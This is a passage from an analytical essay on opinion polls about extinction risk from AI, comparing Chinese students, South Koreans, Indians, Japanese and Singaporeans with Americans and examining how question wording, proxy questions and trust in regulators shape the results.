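The students also ranked the dangers of AI by how much each concerned them. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes (27%), and existential risk received the second most, ahead of misinformation, inequality, political tension and bias. When Corvino and Li also counted lower choices, misinformation moved ahead of existential risk, which ranked third overall.

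The article doesn't give the exact share of students who chose existential risk as the most concerning thing about AI, but its other results narrow the range. If the list had seven items, the six other than surveillance shared about 73% of the first-choice votes. Existential risk was the most popular of those six, so it must have had at least about 12% of the votes, but less than surveillance's 27%.

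That range includes the 17% who agreed that AI could threaten the human race, so the two results need not conflict. A sizeable minority of students may have taken the danger very seriously while most others dismissed it. Some may have put existential risk first because it would be so terrible, even though they thought it improbable. A student worried about surveillance might have been thinking of permanent tyranny rather than extinction.

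### How far to trust the students' answers

Corvino and Li warn against extrapolating from students at the two most elite universities in Beijing to China as a whole. These students also stand to gain more from AI than most Chinese workers do. Their views may still matter to policy, since many future officials and company heads will come from the same campuses.

Translation may also have introduced error. Corvino and Li found no natural Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI", a common English term for systems that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, so they wrote "frontier AI" instead. Any respondents who took that to mean the best models available today would have been judging a much weaker technology than the American pollsters had in mind.

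Corvino and Li also worry that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think the authorities want. The answers were anonymous, but each student gave a WeChat ID, the account name on China's main messaging app, to collect a payment of 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). A cautious student might have hesitated to criticise AI, which the government promotes.

It isn't clear that such caution lowered the 17%. Corvino and Li expected it mainly in their questions about government regulation and cooperation with the United States. Among the students, 85% supported regulation, which fits official policy, but so did 82% of respondents in a 2022 American poll. The students also chose surveillance as AI's most concerning danger, which is a bold answer for people afraid of the state. If they were willing to say that, they probably felt free to say that AI might kill everyone, a risk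 Chinese leaders have treated as a suitable subject for international safety talks.

The year between the American polls of 2023 and the students' answers also complicates the comparison. In spring 2023, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development had just been in the news. By April 2024, far fewer people were discussing it, which may explain part of the gap on the question about a pause.

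### Surveys by the Center for Long-term AI

The Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing research organisation run by the scientist Zeng Yi, has surveyed other groups of Chinese people. Corvino and Li describe two of these surveys and mention no direct question about extinction in either, but both are relevant to how seriously Chinese respondents take very powerful AI.

One survey covered young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields. It found that 76% thought "strong AI", a term that covers human-level AI and superintelligence, could be achieved. Most thought it could not arrive before 2050, and about 90% reportedly expected it only after 2120. The last figure is so extreme that it may be a reporting error, but even going by the 2050 date, most respondents thought the most dangerous kind of AI was decades away. A person with that view could accept that AI might one day kill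 everyone and still have no reason to worry about it now.

The centre's other survey asked about the open letter's proposed pause. Of its respondents, 27% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and 6% supported a pause on all research into large AI models. If these were separate answers to one question, a third of respondents wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% among Corvino and Li's students.

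Those are low figures by American standards. But when the centre asked whether every large AI model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance, 91% said yes. Opposing a pause therefore did not mean being indifferent to danger in general. People may reject a pause because they think it is unworkable or fear that other countries would ignore it. Support for safety rules does not show that people fear extinction either, since someone who had never thought about extinction could still want a rule against biased hiring software.

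### From 4% to 73% in one country

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI in many different ways, so American polls can show how much the wording matters. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reviewed American polls in 2023 and concluded that answers about extinction by 2100 depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question. Later polls have further widened the range of answers.

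Some pollsters list AI with other possible causes of human extinction and limit how many each person can choose. The polling company YouGov allowed three choices when it surveyed people in nine Western countries in August 2025. Other pollsters offer no list. In earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit organisation, people wrote down likely causes in their own words. Rethink Priorities notes that this prevents respondents from choosing a danger they had never heard of before the survey.

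Public First, polling for the American news organisation Politico, asked 2,064 American adults about AI alone between 13 and 15 September 2026. Respondents rated the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate.

The table puts these beside American results from other polls.

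| What people had to do | Pollster and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the single most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | About 4% chose AI |
| Write down likely causes of extinction | Existential Risk Observatory | About 7% mentioned AI |
| Choose three likely causes from a list | YouGov, August 2025 | 9–16% chose AI across nine Western countries, including the United States |
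| Say whether extinction from AI is likely | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Agree that extinction from AI should be a global priority | Elsey and Moss, June 2023 | 59% |
| Rate the risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% said at least moderate |
| Say how concerned they are about AI threatening human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

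One could cite a reputable poll to describe Americans as either almost entirely indifferent to extinction from AI or deeply alarmed by it. Real change over three years explains only some of this range, since Rethink Priorities obtained both the 4% and the 59% from American adults about two months apart.

Ranking questions give low figures for AI because respondents have to choose it over other dangers. In YouGov's poll, between 53% and 65% of people in each country chose nuclear war, which is familiar from history and easy to picture. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 10% for nuclear war and 5% for AI will rank AI lower, even though a 5% chance that everyone dies is still a serious risk. Ranking avoids the problem of respondents tending to agree with whatever statement they are given, but it measures only relative concern.

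Questions about a single danger give high figures because respondents don't have to weigh AI against other threats, and mild answers count. More than a third of Politico's 63% came from people who called the risk "moderate", and it is unclear what they meant. In another Public First poll, listed in the campaign group PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, people in Britain put the probability of extinction from AI at 9%. Many people might call that a moderate risk, and others might call it remote.

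Replacing "extinction" with a softer word can also change the result. In *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) used a statement close to the Center for AI Safety's, but about preventing "catastrophic risks" from advanced AI. Eighty percent agreed, far more than in any country Deltapoll surveyed. Deltapoll did not survey Australia, so national differences may explain part of the gap, but "catastrophic" also covers many disasters that people find easier to believe in than extinction.

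Wording explains much of the apparent contradiction between South Korea and the Chinese students. Deltapoll gave South Koreans a statement similar to one that 59% of Americans accepted, and 56% of South Koreans accepted it. Corvino and Li asked about a threat to the human race and then asked respondents to rank AI against other causes of extinction. On the ranking, American adults gave the same answer as the students. It would therefore be misleading to treat 56% and 17% as measures of the same attitude in two countries. Americans' own answers differ between the top and bottom rows of the table, where the questions were worded differently.

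The students appear less concerned than Americans about the threat to the human race, even after allowing for differences in wording between the two questions. This is the strongest evidence in these surveys that at least one optimistic group in Asia gives extinction less weight than the American public does.

YouGov's poll also offers a small test, within the West, of whether people who are more optimistic about AI worry less about extinction. In its four English-speaking countries, 25–28% of people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 49% in Spain. But the share who put AI among the top three causes of extinction varied by only seven points across all nine countries, though so few people chose AI that there was little room for large differences.

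The South Korean and Chinese results may also be out of date. South Koreans answered Deltapoll in 2023 and the Chinese students answered in early 2024, before the heads of several AI companies publicly called for slower development. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Opinion in either Asian group could have changed as much as it did among American liberals.

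### Direct questions are missing for most of Asia

Searches in Japanese and Korean found no poll since Deltapoll's that asks the general public in Japan or South Korea directly about extinction from AI. English-language sources contain no poll for India that asks this, and only Deltapoll's for Singapore. In China, the only direct evidence seems to be the students' answers and the few dozen ratings that Brauner and colleagues collected for the statement that AI "destroys humanity", though there may be Chinese-language polls that foreign researchers have not noticed.

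Catalogues of polls suggest that the gap is real. AI Impacts' *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (2022), last updated in January 2024, has one entry under Asian surveys, a 2023 Kyodo News poll in which nearly 70% of respondents wanted AI chatbots regulated. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* is much larger, with 1,785 questions from 50 countries, but it has only two groups of questions on extinction, one with three questions from one country and the other with five questions from two countries. These groups are incomplete, because Deltapoll alone asked its question in nine countries, but they show how rarely pollsters outside a few places ask about extinction.

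Asian pollsters ask about AI fairly often, but mostly about dangers other than extinction. The Japanese communications ministry's yearly white paper on digital technology, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (総務省, 2026), includes a survey about concerns such as leaked personal data, convincing fake videos and criminal use of AI. The concern closest to extinction is that a bad decision by an AI system will harm people's lives or property, which someone thinking of a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would share.

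The South Korean polling company Hankook Research has asked about feelings towards AI for several years. Its *2025년 인공지능 인식조사* (한국리서치, 2025) covers an online survey of 1,000 adults in June 2025. None of the 17 items in the full tables, which range from interest in AI to its effects on inequality and privacy, mentions extinction. But Hankook did ask about fear, a stronger word than the "nervous" in the Ipsos surveys. Of the respondents, 79% felt hopeful anticipation about recent progress in AI and 60% felt fear, so at least 39%, or about half of those who were hopeful, felt both. Most of the fear was mild, with 12% feeling it very strongly and 48% to some degree.

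The breakdowns in 한국리서치's *2025 인공지능 인식조사* (2025) show that more hopeful groups were often more afraid.

| Group of South Koreans | Felt hopeful anticipation | Felt fear |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in AI | 86% | 62% |
| Not interested in AI | 57% | 53% |
| Aged 70 or over | 86% | 66% |
| Aged 18–29 | 78% | 46% |

People interested in AI were more hopeful than the uninterested and somewhat more afraid. The same share of both groups, 37%, felt hostile towards AI, so a tendency among interested people to say yes to every feeling doesn't explain the difference well. South Koreans over 70 were the most hopeful age group and, together with people in their fifties, the most afraid. These are group averages, so they don't show that the most hopeful individuals were also the most afraid. But they do show that Hankook's interviewees, who could have been asked about extinction, were not all enthusiasts.

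Korean readers hear about such questions through answers from abroad. In September 2026, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported a poll of 1,206 American adults by the broadcaster CNN and the polling company SSRS. It found that 88% were concerned that AI might one day surpass human intelligence (임, 2026, *“AI가 무섭다”…美 10명 중 9명, 기술 발전에 ‘기대보다 우려’*).

Pollsters in India would have to put a direct question about extinction to both the urban, connected people who dominate Ipsos' samples and the many others who have heard nothing about AI.

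## What questions about worry, control, priority and trust can show

Surveys in most of Asia haven't asked directly about extinction, so current opinion there has to be inferred from proxy questions. Two imaginary people can show how well a proxy works. Hana, in Osaka, thinks a future AI might kill everyone, but she loves her translation app and expects no other harm. Vikram, in Pune, finds talk of extinction silly but expects software to take his accounting job. A good proxy question would get a worried answer from Hana and a calm one from Vikram.

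The Ipsos question about whether AI products make people nervous would probably get the opposite answers, since Hana is happy with the products and Vikram isn't. Other pollsters have asked about matters closer to extinction, such as how serious AI's dangers are and whether people could lose control of it.

### How serious young people think the dangers are

The figures in GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* come from an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025. The research company asked people how serious they considered various global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". It published the share of Generation Z (people born since about 1997) who chose "very serious", the strongest of four answers. The table compares ten of these figures with the share of adults who told Ipsos a few months earlier that AI products excite them.

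| Country | Generation Z: AI's dangers are "very serious" | All adults: AI products make me excited |
|---|---|---|
| India | 40% | 65% |
| United States | 40% | 38% |
| Indonesia | 39% | 80% |
| Singapore | 30% | 67% |
| Germany | 24% | 45% |
| South Korea | 21% | 69% |
| Spain | 20% | 45% |
| China | 13% | 84% |
| Japan | 12% | 46% |
| Thailand | 12% | 79% |

Across the ten countries, the share of people who call AI's dangers very serious barely falls as excitement about AI rises. The correlation is −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few cases. If people in more hopeful countries saw less danger in AI, that share should fall more clearly.

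Young Indians were as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious (40% in both countries), although Indian adults were far more excited about AI than American adults. This counts against the assumption that hopeful publics have little fear of AI, and Indonesia is an even clearer case. Indian respondents often choose the ends of answer scales, so their 40% may represent less alarm than the American 40%. But even if a quarter of the young Indians who answered "very serious" would have given a milder answer had they used the scale as Americans do, India's figure would still be 30%, the same as Britain's.

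People in Japan are neither hopeful nor worried about AI, which shows that a public can be unexcited about AI without being alarmed. If young Japanese people discount the risk of extinction, optimism is probably not the reason. They may also be more worried than the 12% figure suggests, because many may have avoided the extreme answer and chosen "somewhat serious", and GlobeScan's chart omits those responses.

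China and Thailand fit the pattern of optimism with low concern well, and South Korea fits it fairly well. Singapore is harder to classify, because its young people were as likely as young Britons to call the dangers very serious.

The figures don't show a general divide between East and West, although GlobeScan emphasises the contrast between the United States and China. The average is 23% across the nine markets in South, East and South-East Asia, and 21% across the nine in Europe, excluding Türkiye. Italy has the same figure as China, and comparing Italy with India alone would suggest that Asians are more worried. English-speaking countries stand out, with an average of 33% across the United States, Australia, Britain and Canada.

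Hana and Vikram would both call AI's dangers very serious, so a high figure doesn't show that people fear extinction. GlobeScan discusses the answers mainly in terms of jobs and economic opportunity, which are Vikram's concerns. A low figure is more informative, because anyone who considers extinction from AI a very serious problem should also call AI's dangers very serious. Taken literally, the Chinese figure means that at most 13% of young people there see extinction from AI as a very serious problem. That is close to the 17% of elite students who agreed in 2024 that AI could threaten the human race.

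This ceiling is less convincing for South Korea, where 21% of Generation Z called AI's dangers very serious, but 56% of adults had agreed in 2023 that preventing extinction should be a global priority. Agreeing to a priority is easier than choosing the strongest answer on a scale, and the two samples differ in age. Still, South Korea came first of nine countries on the direct question and Germany last, while GlobeScan's figure is slightly higher for Germany. Using perceived seriousness as a proxy would therefore have ranked these two countries in the wrong order.

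Worry about AI may vary a good deal with age. In a survey by Hankook Research (한국리서치), 7% of South Koreans aged 18 to 29 said they felt strong fear about recent progress in AI, compared with 18% of those aged 70 or over. A figure for Generation Z may therefore understate how worried the whole country is. The samples are also small. GlobeScan interviewed an average of about 970 people per market, and if a quarter of them belonged to Generation Z, sampling error alone could move each figure by four to six points.

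The 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, from which The New York Times took its figures on China and the United States, also suggests that people in emerging economies may be more optimistic about AI without being less worried about it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people across countries have similar views and experiences of AI's risks. Yet about half of people in emerging economies think the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies, and more of them expect and experience benefits. If perceived risks are about the same, most of the gap must come from differences in perceived benefits.

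This finding applies to India and China but not to Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which are advanced economies. The risks include harms that people can already see, such as election manipulation by AI content and bots, which worried 64% of respondents. The finding seems hard to reconcile with GlobeScan's results, where the share of worried young people is more than three times as high in India as in Japan. But GlobeScan counted only the strongest answer to a single broad question, which would exaggerate differences between countries where people use the scale differently.

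### Fear of losing control

Hana has good reason to worry about people losing control of AI, because an AI could kill everyone against its makers' wishes only if nobody managed to stop it. Vikram has no such reason, so questions about control are probably the best proxies for concern about extinction. However, they miss people who fear that terrorists will design a deadly virus using an AI that is still under human control, and they include people who expect AI to rule over humanity without killing it.

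Even this proxy can mislead. In the small study by Brauner and colleagues, the Chinese participants thought the destruction of humanity more likely than the Germans did, although the two groups' answers about control suggested the reverse.

The British research company Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Japan and Singapore. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents said that scenarios in which AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety. That phrase is much closer to Hana's fear than "the dangers of artificial intelligence" is.

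Zhang and Johnson describe these fears for the 15 countries together, which doesn't show how common they are in any one country. Just over a third of all respondents ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. An overall share of 34% would be possible even if nobody in India ranked it there, provided the national samples were of equal size and the other 14 countries averaged about 36%.

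The published country results concern optimism instead. The United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive country, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Singapore seems to be an exception among rich countries. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports a widespread and persistent belief in Singapore and India that AI will be good for society. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that Asian and emerging markets have stayed far more optimistic than the West.

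The survey found great optimism in India and Singapore, and a widespread fear of losing control across all the countries polled, taken together. Many Indians and Singaporeans may well hold both views, but these results are equally compatible with the fear being concentrated in North America and Europe.

The survey also shows why pessimism about AI in the West is a poor guide to fear of extinction. According to Dahlkamp, the share of Americans who thought AI would make society better fell from 40% in 2025 to 31% in 2026, and the share who expected it to make society worse rose from 36% to 40%. But their most common worries were misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs, so much of the growing gap in optimism between the United States and Asia could come from Americans who think like Vikram.

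Public First did not include South Korea, and Hankook Research's (한국리서치) 2025 survey there did not ask about losing control of AI. The closest of the six predictions it asked about was that AI will weaken human abilities. 59% agreed, up from 52% a year earlier. Most respondents were probably thinking of problems such as students no longer being able to write an essay without a chatbot, rather than humans gradually surrendering control to machines.

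Another statement was that progress in AI will benefit humanity, and 78% agreed. Almost as many, 77%, expected AI to make invasions of privacy worse, so at least 55% must have agreed with both. In addition, 81% agreed that AI will drive economic growth and 68% that it will widen the gap between rich and poor. These answers confirm that most South Koreans expect both good and harm from AI, but they don't show whether someone fears extinction, since Hana and Vikram could give identical answers to all six statements.

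### Good feelings about AI in general

In September 2026 Gallup published a survey of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup carried out the survey with Microsoft (GZERO Media, 2026, *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US*). If positive feelings showed that a public discounts extinction risk, nearly every public in the survey would discount it, so doing so would not be distinctively Asian.

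These feelings are the weakest proxy for fear of extinction. Hana, who loves her translation app, would probably report a positive feeling and Vikram a negative one, so a pollster who used the answers to find people with that fear would pick Vikram and miss Hana.

Gallup's results show that enthusiasm for using AI can coexist with fear of where it leads. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, notes that optimism outweighs concern across the 37 countries even though worry is high in Western ones. A respondent can like a tool she uses every morning and still dread what its successors will do, and when asked about her overall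 feeling, she has to decide which of the two to report.

People can express very different attitudes when asked about a particular effect of AI. Days before Gallup's results appeared, Pew Research Center published a survey of 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports a mixture of concern and excitement, along with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. In the same week, a newspaper could have cited one reputable pollster to report that the world was optimistic about AI and another to report that it was pessimistic, but neither finding is about extinction.

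The size of the positive share also depends on whether people can choose a middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% took it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative than positive views, so that finding does not depend on one pollster's wording. But comparing the 9% with an Asian figure from a survey without a middle answer would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two publics.

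Another problem is that people feel differently about different uses of AI. In 2024, the International Social Survey Programme asked people in 29 countries about particular uses of digital technology, including AI and robots. About six in ten worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half with being operated on by a robot. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that reactions depend on the use, and that a general question can miss much of what people think.

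People in Japan, for example, are among the least excited about AI products in the Ipsos surveys, yet Bautista and colleagues found that Japanese and South Korean respondents appeared consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery. If feelings about AI products in general don't even carry over to driverless cars, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to an AI that could end humanity.

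Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest was between people in the same country. Suppose the share is 6% and attitudes follow bell curves. Take one country whose average worry is one standard deviation above the mean of the country averages, and another whose average is one standard deviation below it. A random person from the first country would be more worried than a random person from the second only about 64% of the time. Nationality would therefore be a poor guide to how worried someone is about AI. Attitudes to extinction could differ more between countries than attitudes to driverless cars do, but nobody seems to have measured this.

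### Believing in a danger without putting it first

When pollsters ask people to name the most important issues facing their country, few choose AI, but those who don't may still believe it is dangerous. In the American poll for The Argument, most of the voters who expected AI to cause human extinction left it out of their top two issues.

By Jain's figures, 27% of voters expected extinction, but 25% did so without naming AI as a priority, so only about 2% did both. That 2% is roughly a third of the 6% who named AI, though rounding could change this share considerably. Most voters who prioritized AI therefore probably did so for other reasons, and as a group they may have been hardly more likely than voters in general to expect extinction.

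Naming AI as a top issue was therefore almost useless in this poll as a proxy for belief in the risk of extinction. Hana might believe in the risk but name the cost of living because she has to pay her rent this month, while Vikram might name AI because of his job.

Americans are among the most pessimistic publics in every recent international survey of AI, so optimism can't explain why only 6% of them named it as a top issue. If a poll found the same percentage in India, that wouldn't by itself show that hope had made Indians complacent.

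Jain and a colleague at The Argument suggest that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters in their poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. The two analysts expect opinion to move quickly once a danger becomes real, and one of them fears that it would take a crisis. If they are right, a low ranking for AI in Singapore or South Korea would mainly mean that people there have not yet suffered much from it, and the ranking could change within months.

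Public First's question about top concerns is hard to interpret. A third of respondents across 15 countries chose "AI development", a much larger share than the 6% of American voters, but they were ranking concerns for the next five years and may have been able to name more than two. Someone who ranks it highly may also be hopeful about AI and worried that their country will fall behind.

### Does trust in regulators explain calm?

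Optimistic publics may fear AI less because they trust their governments to control it. Lily Kuo's article on China described confidence that Beijing could shut down a dangerous machine. In 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 74% of Indonesians, 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks, according to Poushter and colleagues. In a different survey, reported in Stanford's AI Index, Singaporeans trusted their government the most to regulate AI, at 81%, and Americans the least, at 31%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap*.

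The Indian figure can't reflect only opinions about AI policy, because just 46% of the Indians whom Pew interviewed had heard or read anything about AI. Even if all of them trusted their country to regulate it, another 43% of respondents must have expressed trust after saying that they had heard nothing about AI or being unable to say whether they had. These respondents were probably expressing confidence in the government in general. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries, supporters of the governing parties are more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners did so in March 2025, shortly after a Republican president took office, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

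Trust could affect how people think about the risk of extinction in two ways. It might make AI itself seem less dangerous. Or people might see the danger clearly but expect the authorities to manage it, just as airline passengers know that an unmaintained aircraft would kill them but rely on inspectors to ground it.

A simple formula shows the difference. Let *h* be the chance that AI would cause extinction if nobody controlled it, and *m* the chance that the authorities would prevent this. A person's overall estimate of the risk is then

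*h* × (1 − *m*).

Suppose a woman in Delhi puts *h* at 20% and *m* at 90%, and a man in Chicago puts *h* at 4% and *m* at 50%. Both would tell a pollster that the chance of extinction is 2%, but she thinks uncontrolled AI is five times as dangerous as he does. If a scandal reduced her confidence in the authorities to 50%, the same as his, her estimate would rise to 10%.

Whether the woman in Delhi discounts the risk depends on what "discount" means. She thinks extinction is unlikely and may not worry much about it. But she has good reason to want the government to make preventing it a priority, because her low estimate depends on the government doing so. By contrast, someone who thinks AI is harmless would see strict regulation as a waste of money.

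The evidence from India fits the idea that people see a danger and expect the authorities to manage it. In Pew's face-to-face national survey, 89% trusted their country to regulate AI. In GlobeScan's online survey of young Indians, 40% called AI's dangers very serious. If young Indians online are as trusting as the nation as a whole, at least 29% of them hold both views, or nearly three quarters of those who call the dangers very serious. These people evidently trust their country to regulate AI without believing that AI is safe. The assumption of equal trust may be wrong because the samples differ, and we also don't know whether respondents had extinction in mind.

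Hankook Research's surveys in South Korea suggest that confidence in the authorities is not the main influence on fear of AI. The share of people who said the country was preparing well for problems caused by AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 23% in 2025, but the share who were afraid of AI did not fall (58% and then 60%). People aged 18 to 29 were by far the least afraid, yet they were about as likely as everyone else to think the country was preparing well (21%). People who noticed AI's progress in daily life were slightly more confident in the country's preparations than those who didn't (25% against 18%) and also more afraid (62% against 53%). These are comparisons of averages, and preparing for problems is not the same as preventing extinction. But half of South Koreans thought the country was not preparing well, so trust in regulators can hardly explain why so many of them are hopeful.

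Trust could also create a correlation between optimism about AI and lack of fear. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. If confidence in the government makes people both hopeful and unafraid, their optimism will predict their lack of fear without causing it. The prediction would then fail wherever people are hopeful for other reasons, as many South Koreans seem to be.

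Another reason to doubt that trust in one's own government should make extinction seem unlikely is that an AI capable of killing everyone could come from another country. In Public First's survey, most people in India and Japan saw the United States as the dominant power in AI, and Dahlkamp reports that people in the 11 countries other than the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam saw China as the leader. Indians who trust their government to regulate AI have no obvious reason to think that it could stop a dangerous system in California. Pew found much less trust in the foreign governments that could stop one. Across the 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China. If trust in one's own government nevertheless makes people less afraid of extinction, it probably does so through a general feeling of safety rather than a judgement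 about who could stop such a system.

American politics provides a rough test of whether trust affects concern about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's polls, liberals' concern rose sharply as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, which is what we would expect if losing confidence in the government had made them more worried. But conservatives had presumably gained confidence, and their concern hardly changed. Liberals may instead have become more concerned because they came to distrust the heads of AI companies.

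A pollster could find out which kind of trust people in India or Singapore have by asking each person two questions: how likely AI would be to cause extinction if governments did nothing to control it, and how likely it is given what they expect governments to do. If trusting people gave low answers to both, trust would seem to go with thinking AI harmless. If they gave a high answer to the first and a low answer to the second, that would mean they see the danger and rely on the authorities.

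An experiment could show whether trust causes the difference. Researchers could tell a random half of the respondents about a real failure by their country's regulators before asking the two questions. If trust had made AI itself seem safer, the news should raise these respondents' estimate of the danger from uncontrolled AI. If they already saw the danger but relied on the authorities to manage it, the news should raise only their estimate of the risk under their current government.

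## Which existing data could test the claim, and how

The most direct way to test whether optimists discount the risk of extinction is to compare the same people's answers to two questions. One must name human extinction, and the other must ask how much good AI will do, without asking people to subtract the harm. Analysts also need respondent-level data (each person's answers) or at least a cross-tabulation, a table showing how people who gave each answer to one question answered the other.

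A balance question, which asks whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, is a poor substitute for a question about benefits alone, because fear of extinction can change the answer. In a hypothetical sample of 200 people, 100 expect AI to do great good and 100 expect little. Half of each group worry about extinction, so hope and worry are unrelated. A pollster asks everyone the balance question. The 50 unworried people who expect great good say yes. Of the 50 worried people who expect great good, 30 say yes and 20 say no, because extinction would be so terrible. Everyone who expects little good says no. The pollster then counts 80 optimists, of whom 38% worry about extinction, and 120 others, of whom 58% do. The gap of about 20 points comes entirely from the form of the question.

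### What the main surveys asked

Google commissioned a survey from Ipsos each year from 2023 to 2025. The first covered 17 countries (Ipsos, 2024), and the second covered 21 and added South Korea (Ipsos, 2025). Ipsos published the third as *Our Life With AI 2025*. Sagun Trajano, Seet and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,014 adults in Singapore for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies and reported the results in *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore*. AI Impacts includes the World Risk Poll, a study by the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, in its list of global surveys.

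In the table, "none reported" means that the published results include no question about extinction, though the full questionnaire may have contained one.

| Survey | Countries, out of the four | Year | Extinction asked? | Benefits asked separately? | Data access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deltapoll, for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Japan, South Korea, Singapore | 2023 | Yes, as a global priority | No, a balance question | Data tables |
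| Pew Research Center | India, Japan, South Korea | 2025 | None reported | No, a balance question | National percentages; Pew usually releases respondent-level files later |
| Ipsos' own yearly survey | All four | 2025, 2026 | None reported | Partly: excitement and nervousness are separate, benefits and drawbacks are not | National percentages |
| Google and Ipsos | India, Japan, Singapore; South Korea from 2024 | 2023–2025 | None reported | Yes, in 2025 | National percentages |
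| World Risk Poll | Worldwide survey | 2021 | None reported | No, whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm | Respondent-level file |
| Public First | India, Japan, Singapore | 2026 | None reported, but fear of losing control | No, whether AI will make society better or worse | Summary |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | All four | 2025 | None reported | Yes, alongside a balance question | Published report |
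| Japanese communications ministry (総務省) | Japan | 2026 | No | Not in its list of risks | National percentages |
| Sagun Trajano and colleagues | Singapore | 2024 | None reported | Yes | National percentages |
| Hankook Research | South Korea | 2025 | No | Yes | Tables by age and other groups |

No survey of the general public in these four countries seems to meet every requirement. Deltapoll's comes closest, because the same people answered a question about extinction and one about the balance of benefits and risks. If the published tables do not already split the answers on extinction by the answers on benefits, Deltapoll could quickly produce that split from its own data. That split would give the first comparison of optimists with other people in Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The question about benefits and risks would probably exaggerate any gap between the two groups, so finding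 no gap would be more persuasive than finding a small one.

Deltapoll also asked whether people worried about humans losing control of AI and about AI helping to design biological weapons. With the full file, an analyst could check whether optimists who support making extinction risk a priority also worry about these two ways AI might cause extinction.

The 2025 Google survey has the opposite strengths. It asked directly how likely society as a whole is to benefit from AI. It also asked people to weigh their excitement against their concern, and two of the four answers let them report both.

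| Country | Society is very or somewhat likely to benefit | Excited only | Both excited and concerned | Concerned only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 80% | 31% | 60% | 9% |
| Japan | 72% | 10% | 65% | 24% |
| Singapore | 81% | 11% | 74% | 14% |
| South Korea | 83% | 19% | 74% | 6% |
| United States | 55% | 6% | 61% | 32% |

Even in India, most respondents reported at least some concern about AI's risks, but nobody knows how many were thinking of extinction. Google and Ipsos already interview about 1,000 people in each of the four countries, so they could find out by adding one question to their next survey.

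In the Singapore survey, Sagun Trajano and colleagues asked people to list, in their own words, the ways AI will cause harm, and received 1,016 responses. Nearly half were about cybersecurity threats such as scams, a third about social effects such as job loss and misinformation, and 7% about military use. The published categories do not include extinction, but a researcher with the original responses could count how many people mentioned it. That count would be a minimum for how many worry about extinction, because people often don't think of everything that worries them when answering an open-ended question.

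The same survey had separate questions on whether AI will be used for good and whether it will be used to cause harm. About 65% agreed with the first and 51% with the second, so at least 16% agreed with both. This is another sign of mixed feelings, but "harm" covers everything from scams to human extinction.

### Data from China and Taiwan

The survey on military AI by Jungherr and colleagues is the closest existing model for the missing dataset. In January 2026, respondents in China, Taiwan and seven other countries rated AI's benefits and risks in separate sets of questions, and the risks included "existential threats to humanity". The team used the answers to explain support for military AI, but anyone with the respondent-level file could use them to compare how people who are optimistic about AI's benefits and other respondents rate existential threats.

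Some respondents may have taken "existential threats" to include tyranny or economic collapse. Even so, this file could test the claim for China much better than the students' answers from 2024, because its sample extends beyond a single campus and its questions are more recent. Adding the same questions to a survey in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India would extend the comparison to the other countries most relevant here.

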